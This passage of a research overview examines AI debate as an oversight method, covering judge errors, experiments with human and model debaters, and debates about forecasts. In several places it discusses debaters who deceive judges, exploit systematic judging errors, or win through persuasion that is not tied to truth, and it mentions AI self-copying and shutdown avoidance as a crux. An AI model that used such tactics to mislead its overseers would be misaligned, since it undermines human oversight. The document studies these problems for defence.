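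A finer split also gives a dishonest debater more judging errors to exploit. If judges are wrong on 1% of leaves at random, a split into ten leaves has a 90% chance of containing no errors. With 100 leaves that falls to 37%, and with 1,000 it is close to zero. Honest debaters who know where judges err can avoid those leaves, but only if their case doesn't depend on them.

Developers could choose which leaves to check at random instead of letting the debaters choose. Zhang and colleagues describe an organizer checking an AI system's claim that a conference schedule has no conflicts. If there are 1,000 requirements and the organizer picks one at random, a bad schedule has at least a one in 1,000 chance of failing the check. The AI can't steer the organizer away from a conflict, but if there is only one, finding it with 95% probability would take about 3,000 such checks.

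Extra checks also make it harder for a true claim to pass, because the person checking can make mistakes. Someone who gets 99% of checks right has a 37% chance of completing 100 without an error. Zhang and colleagues' guarantees apply only to claims with a definite answer, and require a known limit on how often a false claim passes each check. The organizer can calculate that limit for the schedule, but nobody can calculate it for a judge's opinion on whether patients will respond to a text.

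### Allowing for errors in unknown places

Hilton and Irving (2025), writing for UK AISI, ask how debate could still work when judges make systematic errors. They assume that judges are wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions from some range, and that nobody knows which ones.

Their partial remedy is to let Bob choose a set of questions, making up at most a fraction ε of the range, and overrule the judge whenever the debate reaches one of them. If Alice still wins, her argument must survive judges' errors on any set of questions that size. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, she can win exactly when such an argument exists.

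Suppose the range is a set of 1,000 leaves and ε is 1%, so Bob can overrule ten answers. If Alice's plan has ten necessary steps, he can defeat it by overruling just one. If she claims that most of 1,000 studies support reminders, she wins if 520 do, because he can only reduce her total to 510, but she loses if 505 do, because he can reduce it to 495. She could also win with eleven arguments that are each sufficient and share no leaves, since he can defeat at most ten. Like the stability requirement in prover-estimator debate, this favors conclusions with much independent support over plans that need every step to succeed.

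How accurate judges are depends on the range of questions. They might be right about 99% of the questions people normally face, but trained debaters could ask such strange questions that nearly all of them fall within the other 1%. Developers can instead consider the questions that actually come up at the leaves of debates, which they can observe, but they then have to assume that judges are right about 99% of those. That assumption is much less certain when debaters have an incentive to find questions that judges get wrong.

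A reader of Hilton and Irving's post raises the opposite difficulty, using the example of predicting whether computer programs will ever stop running. If the range of questions is very broad, those relevant to any one debate are a tiny part of it, so Bob can overrule the judge on all of them. In the clinic's case, questions about flu reminders make up far less than 1% of what people normally get asked, so Bob could overrule the judge on every one, and Alice couldn't win however good her evidence was.

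Bob's choices also need to be consistent across questions, but a complete list of the questions he would overrule could be impossibly long. Hilton and Irving suggest saving a copy of Bob, called Cliff, at the start of the debate. Whenever a question reaches the judge, Cliff says whether to overrule the answer, and developers then reset him so that he can't adapt as the debate goes on. They can test him on a random sample of questions to check that he doesn't overrule too many. But Cliff would have to work out a great deal in advance, and Hilton and Irving don't know how to avoid that.

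Someone also has to choose ε. The same reader asks how developers could measure it without right answers to check the judges' answers against. The reply is that they could sometimes get better answers from larger teams with more expertise and time. Otherwise, they could raise ε until the system stopped making useful progress, then lower it slightly. They would then know how much error the system can guard against while still making useful progress, but not how often judges are wrong.

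For forecasts, developers could wait for the outcomes and count the errors, at least for plans that somebody carries out. The error rate might be high. When Wen and colleagues asked groups of researchers which of two research ideas had worked better, the majority was wrong about half the time. If ε were 50%, Bob could overrule 500 of 1,000 answers, and Alice couldn't establish that most studies supported her claim even if all 1,000 did.

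## Whether argument settles a disputed forecast

The researchers who tried to pick the better of two research ideas were right about half the time, but nobody argued for either idea. Supporters of debate would expect them to do better after hearing two capable debaters. For that to happen, judges must move towards the truth as they hear more, not just towards whoever argues well. Experiments have found that judges do this on some questions that already have an answer. The evidence on forecasts is thinner and mostly less encouraging.

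### Stories the judge can't read

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) recruited 19 people at New York University, 12 of them from its debate team, to argue about science fiction stories. Each question about a story had one right and one wrong answer. Two debaters read the story and defended one answer each, while the judge never saw the story. In each turn a debater could write up to 750 characters, including up to 250 characters of quotation that the software marked as genuine. After each round, the judge gave a probability, then either stopped or accepted a small penalty to continue the debate.

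For comparison, other judges questioned a single expert, called a consultant, who had to defend the wrong answer half the time. The researchers also ran both formats with GPT-4 in place of the human experts. The table shows how often the judges, who were always human, chose the right answer.

| Who argued | Two debaters | One consultant |
|---|---|---|
| People | 84% | 74% |
| GPT-4 | 78% | 80% |

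Most judges began close to 50% because they hadn't read the stories. Some questions were ambiguous or wrong, so the best achievable accuracy was probably about 92.5%. Debate between people came fairly close to that while revealing only 3.5% of the average story. GPT-4 was a worse debater because it quoted less and often repeated itself. It was also worse than the students at deceiving judges, which made it a less dangerous consultant.

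In a third of the human debates that judges got wrong, they had stopped after one round or immediately after changing their minds, so nobody could answer the argument that had just convinced them. When judges were at least 95% sure, they were right 88% of the time.

### When the judge can see everything

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested debate on nine tasks, with 128 questions each, in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro debated, and either the same model or one of three weaker ones judged.

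On the three tasks where the judge couldn't see an article, debate made every judge except the weakest more accurate than when it answered alone. But the judges did even better when they read the article instead.

In the other tasks, such as mathematics and logic, the judge had the same information as the debaters. On the text-only ones, GPT-3.5 judged slightly better with a debate than without, Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no clear difference, and Gemini 1.5 Pro did worse with a debate. Cutting the debates from three rounds to one made no clear difference on any kind of task.

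Much of this pattern arises because the text is hidden from the judge. A quotation gives the judge a fact they lacked, and the software guarantees that it is genuine. If one debater claims that the captain survived, the other can settle the matter by quoting the last page. When the judge can already see everything, a debater can only help by improving the judge's reasoning, which seems to be harder.

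Argument could still settle a disputed forecast. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* tests whether debate can label a stronger model's answers as right or wrong, so that developers could use the labels as training rewards. A proposer writes a program or solves a grid puzzle and defends its answer. A critic says whether it agrees. A weaker model sees the whole problem and the proposed answer, and gives the verdict.

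The table compares this with hearing only the proposer. The gain is measured in macro-F1, a score out of 100 that gives equal weight to recognizing right and wrong answers. The last two columns show how often judges who reached a correct verdict had worked through the problem themselves.

| Debaters and judge | Gain from debate | Judge checked, proposer only | Judge checked, with critic |
|---|---|---|---|
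| Claude Opus 4.6, judged by Opus 4.5 | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, judged by Gemini 3 Flash | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B, judged by Qwen3.5-35B | 7.3 to 14.0, depending on the prompt | 99% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B, judged by gpt-oss-20B | 1.4 (could be chance) | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, judged by Qwen3-4B | −0.2 (could be chance) | 67% | 53% |

Debate helped in three of the five pairings, where the critic was better than the judge at spotting wrong answers and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two, the critic was no better, and judges tended to report the critic's opinion without testing it. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule. Almost all the gain came from the critic's opening statement, and further rebuttals added nothing measurable.

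The researchers hope to extend the method to tasks such as long-term planning, but haven't tested it there. The difficulty is that a judge can't check a forecast the way they can check a claim about a program. If the critic says a program fails when the list is empty, the judge can trace what it does with an empty list, but there is no similar procedure for checking Bob's claim that patients will ignore the clinic's text.

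Debaters can still bring out facts about a forecast. Alice can quote the English trial, and Bob can show that many of the phone numbers on file are out of date. If the judge didn't know these facts, debate should help for the same reason it helped with the stories. But no document contains this autumn's uptake in the way that the stories contained the answers.

### People who disagreed about AI

The best-known attempt to settle a forecast by argument is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in the summer of 2022. Its 169 participants, who were superforecasters and experts on particular risks, made forecasts and argued in teams to persuade each other. They disagreed most about AI. The median superforecaster gave a 0.38% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median AI expert gave 3%. After months of argument, the two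 groups' forecasts were hardly any closer.

One explanation was that they hadn't engaged deeply enough with each other's reasons. So in April and May 2023 the institute brought together 22 people who disagreed sharply. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes the outcome. The worried participants were all experts in the field, and most of the skeptics were superforecasters. They read material chosen to challenge them and discussed it with the other side. The journalist Dylan Matthews reported that the experts spent a median of 31 hours on this and the superforecasters 80.

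Neither side changed its estimates much. At the end, the median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 (extinction or a collapse that humanity never recovers from) was 20% in the worried group and 0.12% among the skeptics. Matthews concluded that lack of exposure to opposing views can't explain the disagreement, because if it did, so much exposure would have changed more minds.

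The participants also looked for cruxes, questions that would resolve by 2030 and would change their estimates most. One of the best was whether METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, or a similar group would find that an AI had dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The skeptics said such a demonstration would worry them more than theoretical arguments did. The worried group would be somewhat reassured if years of progress passed without one. The participants expected the answer to narrow the 20-point gap between the groups by only about one percentage point.

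Measuring the change in percentage points may understate how much the skeptics moved. A skeptic who goes from 0.12% to 1% has raised their estimate about eightfold but narrowed the gap by less than one percentage point. Still, even the best short-term question they could find would leave most of the dispute unresolved.

The two groups agreed much more about the distant future. For a wider range of severe harms from AI over the next thousand years, the skeptics' median forecast was 30% and the worried group's was 40%. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) also emphasizes that some skeptics see a real chance of catastrophe on that timescale. Much of the disagreement was therefore about how quickly the world will change, and participants had little evidence to settle that question.

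This counts against the hope that long, honest argument between informed people will settle any forecast. It is weaker evidence about debate as a training method, because nobody knows which group was right, and a participant who refused to change their forecast may have been right to refuse. The institute had also picked people for their strong views, whereas the judges of the science fiction debates had none. A judge of the clinic's plan would probably be somewhere in between, with a vague, loosely held belief that reminders help.

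### AI systems that exchange forecasts

AI systems have argued, without a judge, about forecasts that researchers could score. In *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds* (2025), Schneider and Schramm had three models separately forecast each of 202 yes-or-no questions from a Metaculus tournament, read each other's forecasts and reasons, and then forecast again.

When the three models were GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all with the same background information, the group's median forecast improved by about 4% on a logarithmic score. Three copies of one model got slightly worse, though that could be chance. The 4% improvement was the only statistically significant result in four comparisons, and it would not stay significant after a standard correction for multiple comparisons. If the difference between mixed and identical groups is real, it matters for debate because developers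 plan to train debaters against copies of themselves.

Identical models may have little new information to exchange, so Li, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts*, gave three copies of GPT-5.4 mini different evidence. They used 375 questions from the prediction market Polymarket, with up to 30 documents about each. All three copies read the most relevant half of the documents, and each also received its own share of the rest. The copies exchanged forecasts and reasons once, and a formula combined their final answers.

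| Method | Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| One model working alone | 0.201 |
| Ordinary debate, everyone reads everything | 0.202 |
| Divided evidence, no exchange | 0.206 |
| Divided evidence, exchanging forecasts without reasons | 0.211 |
| Divided evidence, exchanging forecasts and reasons | 0.178 |
| The same system, but everyone reads everything | 0.193 |

Ordinary debate put 74% of forecasts on the right side of 50%, compared with 67% for the single model, but its Brier score was no better. That suggests its wrong forecasts were more confident. The advantage of dividing the evidence may be smaller than the table implies, since the system's Brier score averaged 0.189 over three runs, close to the 0.193 it scored when every copy read all the evidence. A third round of discussion made the forecasts worse.

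These results fit the pattern from the stories, where argument helped most when it gave someone information they lacked. Li, Tao and colleagues cite a proof that, under a simple model of how agents revise their beliefs, another round of debate does not, on average, make agents with identical evidence more likely to be right.

But the agents in both studies were cooperating. Nobody assigned them opposite sides, rewarded them for winning, or asked a person to judge between them. An opponent who gains by finding flaws might search harder than a colleague would, but might also invent them.

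### Finding the point a forecast turns on

A debate about a forecast can succeed only if the debaters find the points the forecast depends on. *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* (Reber, Reber and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can name those points in advance. The researchers asked a model which factual questions its forecasts of an event would differ on, then generated many forecasts of that event and compared them in pairs to see where they differed.

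Most of the events were college basketball games. Before Iowa State played Kentucky, the model suggested that free throws might be decisive. Its forecasts actually differed on points such as whether Iowa State had forced 23 turnovers in an earlier game. Reber and colleagues pooled the predicted and actual points of disagreement and grouped those that meant much the same thing. Across 59 games, 13% of the groups contained points from both lists, compared with 39% when the "predicted" and "actual" labels were shuffled at random. So the model was predicting a different kind of disagreement, as well as missing some of the actual ones. On 15 Metaculus events, the overlap was 40%, compared with 71% after shuffling.

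The models were mostly small, and the study counted every disagreement equally, however little it affected the forecast. But if larger models have the same weakness, it is a problem for any protocol in which Alice splits her claim before Bob replies. She could offer a reasonable list of subclaims that leaves out what her forecast depends on. Debate may also be part of the remedy. Reber and colleagues found the real disagreements by comparing finished forecasts, which is close to what Bob does when he reads Alice's case and looks for something to attack.

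*CruxBench* (Dai, Piao and colleagues, 2026) used market prices to measure whether a crux matters. For each of 293 Polymarket questions, a model proposed a crux, which was a smaller question that would resolve within a particular 30-day period. When the crux resolved, the researchers recorded how far the market's forecast of the main question moved, in bits of information. A move from 50% to 57.5%, for example, is about 0.016 bits.

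That was the average for the best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Choosing moments at random gave 0.007 bits, equivalent to a move from 50% to 55%. Choosing the largest movement in hindsight gave 0.129 bits, equivalent to a move from 50% to 71%, though nobody could have predicted all of those movements. Only three of the eight models clearly beat random timing.

Small differences in wording had large effects on a crux's score. After thieves stole jewels from the Louvre, the main question was whether any would be returned by the end of the year. Claude's crux was whether police would identify or arrest a suspect, and the market moved sharply when they did. The crux from DeepSeek's model was whether police would arrest and charge one. The charges came four days later, after the market had reacted, so that crux scored almost nothing.

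When Dai and colleagues told other AI forecasters how Claude's smaller questions, or cruxes, had turned out, the forecasters' average Brier score improved from 0.198 to 0.176. But a judge in a debate has to decide before those outcomes are known. Even if Alice tells the judge that everything depends on whether patients read the text, the judge still has to guess whether they will.

### Moving a judge without informing one

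Suppose a judge faces many forecasts, half of which will come true, and starts at 50% on all of them. After each debate the judge moves to either 80% or 20%. If the new probabilities are well calibrated, the judge's Brier score improves from 0.25 to 0.16. If the judge follows the more fluent debater, and fluency has nothing to do with the outcome, the score worsens to 0.34. Someone watching the debates would see the judge move equally far in both cases.

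Several experiments show how easily judges can be persuaded of a wrong answer. Human consultants who defended the wrong answer about a story fooled their judges 40% of the time. When Kenton and colleagues let a single AI consultant choose which answer to defend, judges found it about equally convincing whether it had chosen correctly or not. Adding an opponent helped judges resist wrong choices but made them somewhat less accurate when the choice was right.

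AI systems have since become much better at persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) found in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that AI systems were more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real-money donations. So a capable system can strongly influence people, and there is no reason to think it can do so only when it is right.

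This isn't a test of debate, however, because a donation has no later outcome that shows whether it was correct, and a canvasser has no equally skilled opponent. Two such systems might still cancel out each other's rhetoric and leave the judge with the evidence. But the results make it risky to assume so, particularly for forecasts, where the judge can't check who was misleading until it is too late to matter.

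### Debaters trained against each other

Supporters of debate can fairly reply that nobody has tested it on forecasts with trained debaters. The participants in the institute's collaboration were busy people with opinions to defend, and the AI forecasters were given only a prompt. Debaters trained over many thousands of rounds might learn which facts change a judge's mind, where an opponent's estimate is weakest, and how to explain that weakness briefly.

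The story experiments give some support to the idea that better debaters help judges reach the right answer. Replacing GPT-4 with skilled people raised judges' accuracy from 78% to 84% in debates but lowered it from 80% to 74% with a consultant. In nearly half of the human debates that judges got wrong, the honest debater had failed to use important evidence, so a better debater might have won. Kenton and colleagues also found that stronger debaters led to more accurate verdicts, though the effect was small.

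More skilled debaters can more easily find the quotation that exposes a lie about a story, but no quotation shows who is right about a forecast, so training rewards whatever persuades the judge. If judges overrate free rides, skilled debaters on both sides will learn to mention them. Developers could reduce this problem by training the judge too, on debates about forecasts whose outcomes are now known. The judge would then learn which kinds of argument tend to come from the side that turns out to be right, although this might not help with plans unlike those in the training set.

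### An experiment that would decide

In the trial proposed earlier for interventions, human judges work alone, with one AI adviser or with two AI debaters. The same design would also work on questions that resolve within about three months. One debater would argue for a higher probability and the other for a lower one, and the judge would give a probability before the debate and after every exchange. Because the questions would still be open, neither the debaters nor the judge could know the answer.

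Judges working alone should have the same documents and as much time as judges who hear a debate, because otherwise a gain from debate might come only from extra reading. Researchers should also record the debaters' own forecasts before the debate. If those are more accurate than the judge's final answer, the judge is only adding error, and developers would do better to score the debaters' forecasts directly.

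*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) recommends reporting at least the Brier score, the logarithmic score and calibration, because any one of them can miss something. In one example, half of the questions are coin tosses and half are rare events with a 5% chance. A forecaster who predicts every rare event perfectly but knows nothing about the coin tosses improves the overall Brier score only from about 0.149 to 0.125. Because rare failures matter in plans, researchers should report scores on them separately.

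The experiment would need about 270 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement like the one Schneider and Schramm found, if the results varied as little as in their clearest comparison. It would need about 1,100 if the results varied as much as when each model had different information. Results would probably vary more with human judges than with models.

One way to check the verdicts before the outcomes are known is to have the same two systems swap sides and debate each question again in front of a new judge. If the second judge gives a very different probability, the verdict depends on which system argued which side, and at least one of the judges has been misled.

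Researchers should then train the debaters to win these judges' verdicts and repeat the experiment with new questions. If judges who hear the debates predict outcomes better than judges working alone, and their advantage grows as the debaters improve, argument can help settle forecasts, at least short-term ones. If the judges become more confident without becoming more accurate, the debaters are learning to exploit them.
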